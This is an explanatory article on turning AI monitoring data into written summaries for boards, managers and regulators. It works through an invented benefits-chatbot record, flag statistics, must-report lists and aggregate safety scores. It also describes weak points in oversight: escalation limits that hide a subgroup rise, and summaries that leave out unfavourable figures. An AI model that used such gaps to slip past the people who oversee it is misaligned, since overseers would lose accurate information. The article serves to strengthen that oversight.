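# Turning AI monitoring data into written summaries for non-expert overseers

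## What AI monitoring data are and who has to read them

AI monitoring data are the measurements an organisation collects about an AI system in use, such as how many requests it handled, how long each answer took, how often a safety detector raised an alarm, and what human checkers found. Most are telemetry, which is data a system automatically records about its own operation. A busy chatbot can produce millions of these records a month.

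A non-expert overseer is a person who has authority over an AI system's use but lacks the training to interpret its monitoring data without help. Board members, hospital managers, ministers and many regulators fit this description. They can read a page or two of prose, so a person or program has to put the numbers into sentences, choosing which ones to mention, what to compare them with and how strongly to word the findings. The summary must not omit or distort the facts the overseer needs to make a decision.

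### What a running system records

Developers test AI systems before release, but a test cannot reproduce everything that real users do, and a language model may give different answers to the same question. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) gives this as the reason to keep measuring after release. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is based on 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in spring 2025. It sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. NIST prescribes no metric for any of them, so the last column below gives one plausible choice for a chatbot that serves the public.

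| Category | Guiding question | A metric that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of a fixed set of test questions that it answers correctly |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Response time that 95% of requests stay under, in seconds |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Share of conversations in which the user asks for a human adviser |
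| Security | Does the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Attempts per 10,000 conversations to make it ignore its instructions |
| Compliance | Does it keep to the relevant laws and directives? | Share of conversation logs that staff delete by the legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Gap between language groups in the share of users who go on to claim a benefit |

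Some rows are much easier to fill in than others. Servers log response times automatically. For functionality, workshop attendees mostly knew what they wanted to measure but lacked the means. Rao and colleagues describe missing sets of correct answers to check against, and labels that arrive late or never. For large-scale impacts, the metrics themselves are still under discussion, partly because a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not show up in any single case. Attendees also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data happen to be available. A monthly summary has the same weakness if its writer starts from whatever the servers log.

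In practice, teams record a narrower range of data than the six categories cover. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, ran seven focus groups with 37 participants from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Six groups mentioned summary measures of the model's outputs, five mentioned measures of its input data, and only four mentioned outcomes, such as customer satisfaction or prevented losses. Outcomes arrive late and depend on many things besides the model. Sometimes they can't be observed at all. If a hospital tool prompts an early intervention, nobody learns whether the patient would have come back without it. Some teams address this by withholding the model's action from a small group of cases, but regulation or business risk prevents others from doing so. Overseers therefore often lack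 the figures they would probably most like to have, on whether the system helps or harms people.

### Operational figures, safety figures and flags

Operational figures measure how the system runs, such as delay, failed requests and hours of downtime. They are usually close to complete, because the software logs every request, and they hardly depend on anyone's judgement. Safety figures measure the content the system produced, and all of them depend on judgement. They usually start with a flag, a mark that an automated detector puts on an interaction it classifies as possibly unsafe. Many organisations add a severity level, such as low, medium or severe. Human reviewers can't read everything, so they take a sample of the flagged interactions and decide whether each flag was correct. A flag that a reviewer upholds is called a confirmed flag.

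*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for hospitals, in which frequent, cheap automated screening comes first and people then review the flagged cases more slowly. The paper adds that if a second language model does the screening, that model also needs validation and oversight.

Good operational figures are very weak evidence that a system is safe. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, points out that a system can stay online and return technically valid answers while its fairness, relevance or safety gets worse. Less obvious faults can last a long time. One e-commerce team in Leest and colleagues' focus groups took months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. Operational faults can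 also make the safety figures unreliable, because a detector cannot flag a conversation that the logging software never passed to it.

It is easy to confuse flags with incidents in a monthly report. Suppose a user tells a benefits chatbot that the paperwork is killing her. A self-harm detector flags the conversation, and a reviewer sees within seconds that nothing is wrong. Another user asks whether to declare a second job, gets a confident but false answer, and a year later owes the state money. If no detector looks for that kind of error, the month's count of flags includes the harmless case and misses the harmful one. Even a confirmed flag shows only that an exchange was unsafe, and finding out whether anyone was harmed takes further inquiry. The count also changes when engineers adjust the detector's sensitivity, even if users' experience stays the same.

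*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, which reports a simulated trial of monitoring for radiology software at two sites of Britain's National Health Service, describes monitoring output as an early warning that should prompt a targeted review before a problem reaches patients. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reserves the term "serious incident" for events that lead to harm such as a death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Outside such laws, "incident" has no settled meaning. Rao and colleagues cite complaints that "AI incident" lacks a clear definition and that each public incident database applies its own criteria. An organisation that wants to tell its board about "three incidents" therefore has to first write down what it counts as an incident.

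### The readers and their decisions

An overseer who receives a worrying figure can let the system continue, restrict it, order an investigation, or report the problem to someone with more authority or a legal right to know. Which of these options are realistic depends on the overseer's position.

A hospital manager can restrict an AI tool to certain wards or switch it off, but first she has to know whether the staff can manage without it. Kellogg and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on language models may lose the skills they would need, which makes a deteriorating tool hard to take offline. They also want hospital leaders to decide who is accountable for finding the cause of a decline in the tool's performance, because detecting the decline does not fix it.

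Board members are further from the system. They meet a few times a year, with AI as one item among many, and usually decide whether to keep accepting a risk or pay for someone to look into it. Ministers are in much the same position, but they also answer for the service in public and may have to explain a decision to continue. A regulator is outside the organisation, often sees only what the operator sends, and has to decide whether to open an investigation or order a restriction. Regulators may also lack expertise. Rao and colleagues quote one author's view that "many agencies lack critical capacity regarding algorithmic oversight". Because these readers differ in what they know and what they have to decide, one text will rarely suit them all.

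Ideally, an organization decides how to respond to alarming monitoring data before any appear. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint article on a medical platform, calls for a monitoring plan before deployment that names alert thresholds, responsible persons, escalation routes and the criteria for rolling a system back. The NIST workshops suggest that such plans are often missing. One attendee found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked who could act on a finding.

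### Rules that create such readers

Some overseers choose the role, and others hold it because a law or a public commitment requires somebody to. In the European Union, the AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Legislators have postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products that fall under Annex I. The European Commission's *Article 14* page still contained the requirement in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. The Act also obliges providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, which it calls post-market monitoring. Neither provision prescribes a plain-language summary. The Act expects the people who carry out day-to-day oversight to have competence and training, so the non-expert reader is usually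 one level above them and depends on what they report.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, explicitly requires summaries. Large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. These assessments draw on much more than telemetry, but the official receives a summary without the underlying data, as overseers often do.

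The newest readers are company directors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page text contains four layers of controls and audits, including internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment and an internal team that makes sure those controls work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes a board committee that receives reports. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirement, and the president spoke of "self-policing". Much therefore depends on the reports, because no statute provides a backup if the committee misreads them.

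### What they want from monitoring, and what they cannot use

Almost all published evidence on what overseers want comes from people who are not overseers themselves. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 practitioners who deploy machine-learning models and deal with customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and hiring. The interviewees asked for clear, unambiguous output that leads to an action. They also wanted a human to make the decision, so a monitoring tool should suggest retraining a model but never start retraining unprompted.

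Practitioners' complaints about monitoring are more informative than their wishes. They get angry when a midnight alarm reports a shift that turns out to be nothing, and the researchers expect them to stop reacting to alarms after enough false ones. A monitor may also flag a regular weekend peak in usage as a change, although nobody is interested in it. Other complaints, grouped under "so what", are about whether a finding helps anyone improve results and whether a non-expert would understand it.

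Leest and colleagues also heard about false alarms, and one financial-technology team had obtained a cleaner signal by reacting only when several measures moved together. Participants in their focus groups disagreed about what makes a model correct. Data scientists tended to call a model correct if its predictions matched the real frequencies in the population, while business stakeholders called it correct if it produced the rate of actions that the organisation wanted. This matters for writing summaries because the same figure can be good news to an engineer and bad news to a manager. Only two of the 37 participants were business stakeholders, so this is weak evidence about managers in general.

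The NIST workshops drew a wider group, with 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting. Again, most were people who build, deploy, study or evaluate AI systems. They asked what baseline to compare a figure with and how large a deviation should trigger a review. One attendee said that practitioners ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Another worried that an organisation short of AI experts would have "blind spots and overconfidence". Little else in this literature comes as close to describing the non-expert overseer.

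Overseers probably need a comparison for each figure and some indication of what to do about it, since engineers who know the systems well ask for both. It is less certain that prose is the best way to provide them. Shergadwala and colleagues suggest that monitoring tools could automatically generate natural-language reports so that non-experts can follow the state of a system, but they did not test the idea. Untested proposals are common in this field. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production.

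### Summaries and dashboards

Turning monitoring data into written summaries is a form of data-to-text generation, which means automatically producing text from numbers or other structured data. Most engineers instead use a dashboard, a screen of charts and counters that updates as new data come in.

A dashboard and a written summary differ mainly in who selects the information. The reader of a dashboard decides which chart to open, which months to compare and whether a bump in a line is worrying. Engineers usually prefer this because they can keep investigating, but it is a lot to ask of a director who looks four times a year. The writer of a summary, human or automatic, makes those choices in advance. The text covers a fixed period, puts the comparison into words and stays the same after the meeting, so people can quote it in the minutes and an auditor can go back to it. However, readers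 see only the facts the writer picked and usually cannot tell what else was available. A dashboard can also make an important figure hard to find, but its reader can still look for it.

Experiments are needed to show which of the two is easier for lay readers to understand. The interview research on dashboards doesn't answer this, because it has the same gap as the monitoring studies. *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts (eight academics, four people from industry and four consultants), all of whom know dashboards as makers or researchers.

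### An invented record

The figures below are for a fictitious assistant that answers the public's questions about benefits. A detector scans the conversations and flags some of them, and each month reviewers draw 200 flags at random and confirm or reject each one. The totals include non-English conversations. In November the logging software failed for four days, and the conversations the detector did not scan are additional to the 500,000 it did. To test the detector, staff planted 100 unsafe cases and counted how many it found. The escalation limit is the level of flags at which the team must take the matter to its superiors.

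*Invented monthly record of a public benefits-advice assistant*

| Item | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations scanned | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Flags | 800 | 1,250 |
| Flags reviewed, drawn at random | 200 | 200 |
| Confirmed among the reviewed flags | 40 | 50 |
| Non-English conversations scanned | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Flags on non-English conversations | 80 | 375 |
| Further conversations not scanned | no entry | about 77,000 (four-day logging outage) |
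| Random audit of scanned conversations | no entry | 3,000 read, no severe case found |
| Latest detector test | August, earlier version: 80 of 100 planted cases found | no new test |
| Escalation limit | overall flag rate of 0.30% | overall flag rate of 0.30% |

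## Computing and selecting the facts before writing

Before anyone writes a monthly summary, somebody has to turn the raw record into a fact list. This is a set of computed statements, each with its value, period, denominator (the total that a rate divides by) and source field in the record. The writer, whether a person or a program, should then use only this list. Gkatzia (2016), in *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems*, describes a four-stage design for data-to-text systems that Reiter proposed in 2007. The first stage finds patterns in the numbers, the second identifies relations between them, such as cause and effect, the third selects and orders the content, and only the fourth produces sentences. If an early stage introduces a mistake, the overseer will read it even if the summary is well written.

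### Periods, denominators and rates

The first step is to settle which period a figure covers and what to divide it by. In the invented record, the detector scanned 500,000 conversations in November, 25% more than in October, but the logging software worked on only 26 of November's 30 days. Assuming October had no outage, the number of conversations per logged day rose from about 12,900 to about 19,200, or 49%. This is a better estimate of the growth in public demand than the 25%, which describes the detector's workload.

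Whoever compiles the list also has to write down what counts as a case. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures in real use by multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure per query. The result depends heavily on the definition of failure. The paper's strict definition includes only harmful answers, a wider one adds answers in which the model did not refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. The choice affects models very differently. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases. In the invented record, the number of flags is four to five times the number that reviewers would uphold.

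With the denominator settled, the rates are easy to compute. October had 800 flags in 400,000 scanned conversations, or 0.20%, and November had 1,250 in 500,000, or 0.25%. The number of flags rose by 56%, which is the product of two smaller increases:

$$\frac{1{,}250}{800} = 1.5625 = 1.25 \times 1.25$$

The detector scanned 25% more conversations, and each was 25% more likely to be flagged. A headline of "safety flags up 56%" would therefore mix growth in use with a rise in the flag rate. The overall rate is still below the escalation limit of 0.30%.

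### Whether a change exceeds chance

Counts go up and down even when nothing about a system has changed. Statisticians measure the typical size of this chance variation with the standard error. For the difference between the two flag rates it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{800}{400{,}000^2} + \frac{1{,}250}{500{,}000^2}} \approx 0.0001$$

or 0.01 percentage points. The rate rose by 0.05 points, which is five standard errors. Analysts usually treat anything above about two as more than chance, so this rise passes easily.

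The test treats every conversation as independent, although one persistent user can set off dozens of flags. It also accounts only for the variation that comes from counting, and two months of data cannot show how much the rate normally changes from month to month. Hospitals track this kind of change with control charts, which plot a measure over many months between lines that mark its usual range.

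The share of flags that reviewers confirmed rose from 20% (40 of 200) to 25% (50 of 200). The standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 13. No change is well within that range, so samples of 200 are too small to distinguish this increase from chance. Reviewers would have to read well over 500 flags each month for the confidence interval around a five-point increase to exclude zero.

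The number of unsafe conversations may still have risen. If reviewers had read all 1,250 November flags, they would have confirmed about 25%, or about 310, with a range of roughly 240 to 390 because of sampling uncertainty. The same calculation for October gives about 160, with a range of roughly 120 to 200. Even if the true share was 22.5% in both months, the number would have risen from 180 to about 280 because there were many more flags.

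The detector also misses some unsafe cases. If it still catches 80% of them, as an earlier version did in the August test, the 310 confirmable flags imply a total of about 390 in the scanned conversations (310 ÷ 0.8). The range above also ends at 390, but only by coincidence. This estimate is less certain than the 310 because the test had 100 cases, so the true share caught could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, and because real unsafe conversations may be harder to detect than planted ones.

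*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, shows how to report a small count of safety failures. Models failed the safety check in 6 of 72 cases when they followed the policy under study and in 1 of 72 without it. Reporting "six times as many failures" would be true but misleading, because the difference is 6.9 percentage points with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +15.7, which includes zero. *PresenceBench* describes the result as a "sparse observed imbalance, not an attributable effect".

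Overseers rarely get this kind of information. *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2017) examined the reports that boards of English hospital trusts receive. The reports came from 30 hospitals and contained 589 charts, according to *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, which describes a later programme to teach charts that show the role of chance. Only 88 of the 589 charts tried to show it. Of these, 72 used control lines, and only six of the 72 indicated where the lines had been set. AI researchers often leave this information out too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

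### Subgroups

An overall rate averages over groups of users whose experiences may differ widely. In the invented record, splitting the flags by language gives a very different result.

*Flags as a share of scanned conversations*

| Conversations | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| English | 720 of 360,000 (0.20%) | 875 of 450,000 (0.19%) |
| Non-English | 80 of 40,000 (0.20%) | 375 of 50,000 (0.75%) |
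| All | 800 of 400,000 (0.20%) | 1,250 of 500,000 (0.25%) |

The flag rate rose only in non-English conversations, which make up 10% of all conversations and now produce 30% of the flags. The English rate fell slightly, by less than one standard error, so it is best to treat it as unchanged.

The escalation limit is a poor safeguard here because it applies only to the overall rate. The 0.30% limit allows 1,500 flags in 500,000 conversations. English conversations accounted for 875 of these, which leaves 625 for the 50,000 non-English ones. The non-English rate could therefore reach 1.25%, more than six times its October level, before anyone had to escalate.

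The record contains no explanation for the rise. The assistant may be giving worse answers in languages other than English, or the newer version of the detector may be misclassifying those answers. A random sample of 200 November flags would include about 60 non-English ones, but the reviewers' results are not broken down by language. The team could settle much of this by drawing a separate sample of non-English flags and having speakers of those languages read them.

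Many organisations could not produce the table above. In Leest and colleagues' focus groups, only three of the seven teams recorded identifiers that divide data into subgroups, such as device type, and only one had defined groups by their behaviour, such as frequent users. Splitting data also makes false alarms more likely. Someone who compares 20 subgroups of an unchanged system at the 95% level should expect about one. *PresenceBench* corrects for this. The probability of a gap as large as 6 against 1 arising by chance was 0.116 for that comparison alone, and 0.579 after adjustment for the other safety comparisons. The non-English rise, at about 12 standard errors, would remain significant after any reasonable correction.

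### Missing data

During the four-day outage the detector missed about 77,000 conversations, 13% of November's estimated total. The fact list must mark their flags as "not measured" so that nobody reads the gap as zero. If these conversations resembled the rest of the month, they would have added about 190 flags. A flag rate above about 0.62% among them would have put the whole month over the escalation limit. That rate would be high for the assistant overall but is lower than the November rate for non-English conversations, so "below the limit" is certain only for the scanned conversations.

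October's gap is less visible because the record has no entry for unscanned conversations, which could mean that there were none or that nobody counted them. *Missing data as data* illustrates the difference with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglary, burglary is at least rare there. The same answer from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows whether the others were burgled.

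### What a count of zero allows

In November staff read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no severe case. A writer may want to report that severe cases do not occur, but the sample supports a weaker statement. Suppose that a share *p* of all conversations is severe. The probability that *n* random conversations include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still compatible with an empty sample at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

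$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result, 3 divided by the sample size, is called the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations it gives 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the audit is compatible with up to 500 severe cases among the 500,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications in samples of more than 30 operations.

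The limit is much weaker for non-English conversations, the group that matters most this month. Only about 300 of the 3,000 conversations would have been non-English, so the rule gives a limit of 3/300, which means up to 1% of non-English conversations could be severe.

The audit's finding of no severe cases is also consistent with the estimate of 390 unsafe cases, though the two may seem to conflict. The audit counted only severe cases. Even if all 390 were severe, a sample of 3,000 would contain two or three on average, and about one sample in ten would contain none.

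AI developers face the same problem before release. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 test runs of a model typically produce no failure, "but zero is not a rate". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, which is feasible. But a clean result on 520 prompts barely helps distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. For the 3,000 conversations in the invented audit, the same formula gives 22%, which is fairly good evidence for the lower rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would mean reading 30,000 conversations.

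All of this assumes the readers would have recognised a severe case. A reviewer who doesn't know the benefit rules can miss a confident but false answer about them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, how many patients they studied and for how long. The upper limit is also easy to misuse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious 95% bound may backfire when someone uses it in further calculations. For example, an official might budget for 500 severe cases when 500 is the largest plausible number, not the expected one.

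### Deciding what the text will say

The fact list is now longer than most overseers will read. Choosing which facts to report, before deciding how to word them, is called content determination. The choice depends on the text's purpose, reader and length. An engineer looking for the cause of the November rise needs the detector's version history. A board deciding whether to pay for an investigation needs the size of the rise and the number of people it may affect. A two-sentence summary for the board may have to leave out even the audit.

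Gkatzia's survey includes a system for summarising medical histories that selects content by the type of summary and its length. The survey also reports that students and lecturers disagree about what makes a good summary of a student's progress. Experts summarising the same data often mention different events, which makes it hard to build a system by copying them.

Designers often combine fixed content with content that depends on events. Gatt's lecture slides, *Natural Language Generation and Data-To-Text*, use a monthly weather report as an example. The program always includes total rainfall and average temperature, which are routine messages. It creates a "significant event" message about a rainy spell only if it has rained for more than a set number of days in a row. Similarly, a system that writes shift summaries for nurses in neonatal intensive care always reports some items, such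 as the breathing rate, and chooses others by importance, using rules its designers built from interviews with experts.

Selecting facts by importance alone can make a summary incoherent. An earlier prototype of the neonatal system reported that a baby's oxygen reading "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and, one sentence later, "suddenly decreased to 9.3". The reading had risen to 19 in between, but the program had rated that rise as unimportant and dropped it. The designers added a check that finds such gaps and restores the missing event. The benefits assistant's summary would have a similar gap if it reported the jump in non-English flags without mentioning that the detector has changed since its last test. The version number is unimportant by itself, but without it a reader would probably assume that the assistant had become worse.

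Facts for an overseer should be ranked by consequence, meaning how much each fact could change what the reader decides, rather than by the size of a change or the severity of an event. Severe events are too rare to be a good guide on their own. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, notes that serious incidents are relatively infrequent and therefore less sensitive to changes in the quality of care. A report that ranked facts only by severity could open with "no severe cases" every month while the service slowly worsened. The table ranks the November facts by consequence for a board.

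*Fact list for November, ranked for a board*

| Fact | Value | Period and denominator | Source fields | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English flag rate | 0.75%, up from 0.20% | November, 50,000 scanned; October, 40,000 | Non-English flags; non-English conversations | Restrict the service in some languages or order a review |
| Estimated confirmable flags | About 310 (240 to 390), up from about 160 | November, 1,250 flags; October, 800 | Flags; reviewed; confirmed | Accept the risk or pay for an investigation |
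| Conversations not scanned | About 77,000 (13%) | November, about 577,000 in total | Further conversations not scanned | Treat the month's totals as incomplete |
| Share of planted cases found | 80%, earlier version | August, 100 cases | Latest detector test | Order a new test |
| Severe cases in audit | None; rate could be up to 0.1% | November, 3,000 read | Random audit | Pay for a larger audit |
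| Overall flag rate | 0.25%, limit 0.30% | November, 500,000 scanned | Flags; conversations; limit | None required by the rules |
| Share of reviewed flags confirmed | 25%, against 20%; may be chance | 200 reviewed each month | Reviewed; confirmed | None this month |

Other orders are defensible. A minister who has to answer for the service in public might want the audit first. But someone has to rank the facts, and a person who knows the overseer's options will do it better than a program that sorts them by the size of the change.

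### The must-report list

Content determination gives the writer a lot of power. In November, a team that wanted to avoid difficult questions at the meeting could report the overall rate, mention that it is below the limit and leave out the breakdown by language. Every sentence would be true. A must-report list prevents such omissions by specifying the facts a summary has to include. The organisation finalises the list before anyone sees the period's data.

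The timing matters because people who have seen the results will find reasons to prefer the convenient ones, often without meaning to. Kaur compares this to medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led to a requirement that researchers register trials in advance. A fixed list also keeps reports comparable from month to month. An item with no data stays in the report, marked "not measured", so readers can see the gap. *PresenceBench* treats its safety count as mandatory and reports the unfavourable 6 against 1, although the numbers are too small to prove anything.

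Hospital boards show what happens when management chooses what to report. Duckett, in *Abstracts from the Patient Classification Systems International (PCSI) Conference*, describes a 2012 survey in Victoria, Australia, in which virtually all the board members who replied believed that their hospital's care was at least as good as a typical hospital's. He concludes that they were getting inadequate information. A government-commissioned review responded with a standard board report and proposed about 70 additional indicators, which is far too many for a page of prose. The study of eight Australian hospitals found that board dashboards covered a limited range and often relied on measures that the state health department already used, which looks like another case of the streetlight effect.

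For the benefits assistant, a workable list would include the overall flag rate with its limit, the flag rate for each language group, the estimated number of confirmable flags with its range, the number of conversations the detector did not scan, the result and size of any audit, and the date and version of the last detector test. A fixed list won't cover new kinds of failure, so it also needs a rule for significant events like the one in the weather report. The list should be open to revision, but each change should have a written reason and apply only from the next period. Otherwise a team could remove an item in the month when it looks bad.

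### Averages, worst cases and single scores

Many organisations go further and combine their measurements into one figure, which is called aggregation. The rule they use to combine them can matter as much as the data. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clear example. Its Systemic Risk Index scores 18 AI models from 0 to 100, where higher means safer, in four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring method) rather than telemetry. The items are meant to reveal unsafe behaviour, so the scores do not estimate how often ordinary users encounter it.

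The researchers give each model altered versions of every item. Some change the wording or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer, and one places the request in a simulated workplace with documents and a conversation history. All these versions contribute to the score under the average rule, while the worst-case rule takes only the lowest score for each item and the index averages those. If a model scores 100 on four versions of an item and 0 on the fifth, a plain average gives 80 and the worst-case rule gives 0.

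Switching from the average to the worst case lowered every model's score by between 14.76 and 36.59 points. A minimum can't exceed an average, so the differences between models are more interesting than the drop itself.

*Three models with almost the same average score*

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 49.28 |

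On average, these models are within 0.11 points of each other, with Llama the best, but in the worst case Llama is more than 13 points behind the other two. A reader who saw only the averages would think the choice of model hardly mattered.

Worst-case scores also have problems. They tend to fall as testers try more versions, so two reports that used different numbers of versions are not comparable. Faulty items can also distort them. Emmerson and colleagues had a human rater check a sample of altered items, and the rater found that 83% still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% did in the manipulation category. Some of the lowest scores may therefore come from requests that no longer tested the original harm.

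There is a reasonable case for a single headline score. A director with ten minutes can take in one grade and see whether it has changed. An escalation rule also needs a number to compare with a limit. Emmerson and colleagues convert their scores into grades from F− to A+ so that people without technical training can compare models at a glance. Most participants in their small user survey said they understood what the score represented.

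The main objection is that a single score hides the judgements that went into it. In one view of the index, the companies xAI and Z.ai have almost identical overall scores, 59.6 and 59.3, and the same grade of C+. For cyberattacks xAI scores 71.2 and Z.ai 61.1, while for manipulation Z.ai is ahead by 48.1 to 41.4. Treating the two as equal amounts to deciding that these risks are interchangeable. The index also lets users choose how much a model's capability counts, on the reasoning that a more capable model can do more harm:

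$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}$$

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is a capability score and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. With a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50, the same model gets 80 if *w* is 0, about 63 if it is 0.5, and 50 if it is 1. Emmerson and colleagues show users the alternatives because they worry that people read too much into aggregate scores.

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend separately reporting a model's capability, how robustly it behaves and how much its developer discloses, rather than combining such figures. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A team judged by one score will look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not make anyone safer.

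The objections are stronger when the score is the only thing the overseer sees. A headline figure is useful as an alarm if the worst subgroup's figure appears next to it. The first line of the summary for the benefits assistant's board could give the overall flag rate of 0.25%, as long as it also gives the 0.75% rate for non-English conversations.

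## Choosing how the text is generated

Producing a monthly summary involves calculating the figures, choosing which ones to report and writing the sentences. Programmers used to write explicit rules for all three steps, but a language model can now do any or all of them. The methods below differ mainly in how much they leave to the model, which largely determines what kinds of mistakes reach the overseer.

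### Rules and templates

The standard design for rule-based programs goes back to Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale. Their textbook *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (2000) divides the work into deciding what to say, planning the sentences and producing grammatical text. For programs that start from measurements instead of ready-made facts, Reiter's four-stage design from the previous section puts two further stages at the beginning. On the invented record, the whole pipeline would run like this:

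1. Signal analysis finds that the flag rate rose and that four days have no data.
2. Data interpretation finds that the rate rose only in non-English conversations.
3. Document planning puts the non-English rate first.
4. Sentence production chooses the words, merges facts that belong together and takes care of the grammar. The result might be "The flag rate for non-English conversations rose from 0.20% to 0.75%."

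Weather forecasting was one of the first fields to use such programs routinely. In the early 1990s, Canada's weather service used a system called FoG to draft marine forecasts in English and French. About ten years later, researchers at the University of Aberdeen built SumTime-Mousam, which wrote forecasts for offshore oil rigs. It reduced a long series of wind predictions to a few straight lines and wrote a phrase for each point where the wind changed. The neonatal systems from the previous section had a harder task because they had to connect heart rates and oxygen levels with the treatments that staff had recorded. This required many hand-written medical rules. The researchers later tested the texts on hospital staff.

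Many organisations use a much simpler version, the template, which is a fixed sentence with gaps for the values. A template for the benefits assistant could be "The flag rate for [group] conversations was [rate], [up/down] from [previous rate]", with a rule that picks "up" or "down". Templates cost almost nothing to run, the same data always produce the same text, and an auditor can trace each word to a line of code. The expense is in building and maintaining them, because somebody has to write a rule for each statement the report might need and keep it up to date.

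Templates fail when the data contain something their programmer did not expect. For example, October's record has no entry for unscanned conversations, and a template that treats the gap as zero would report "about 77,000 conversations not scanned, up from 0". A faulty rule repeats its mistake every month, but a programmer has to fix it only once. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2025) gives the usual comparison, in which rules provide precision and control, while neural models write more natural and varied text but are prone to hallucinations, meaning statements that the data do not support.

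### Giving a language model the raw numbers

The quickest method is to paste the month's table into a language model and ask for a summary. Nobody has to build anything, and the model can handle an unfamiliar table. However, it has to do the calculating, selecting and writing in one step.

Language models read text in fragments called tokens, so a number reaches them as pieces of text and not as a quantity. *Representing data in words* (Caut, Rouillard and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why models struggle to present numerical data. *LENS* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2025), which turns data from phones and fitness watches into mental-health summaries, points out that long data series can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in. With the invented record, a model might divide the 375 non-English flags by all 500,000 conversations. The result, 0.075%, looks reassuringly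 low but is a tenth of the true figure.

*CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models describe time series (measurements ordered by time). The data came from 11 fields, including air quality, road injuries and retail sales. Models received the numbers, a line plot and background such as units, but no ready-made statistics. The researchers compared the models' descriptions with 1,746 captions that people had rewritten from machine drafts.

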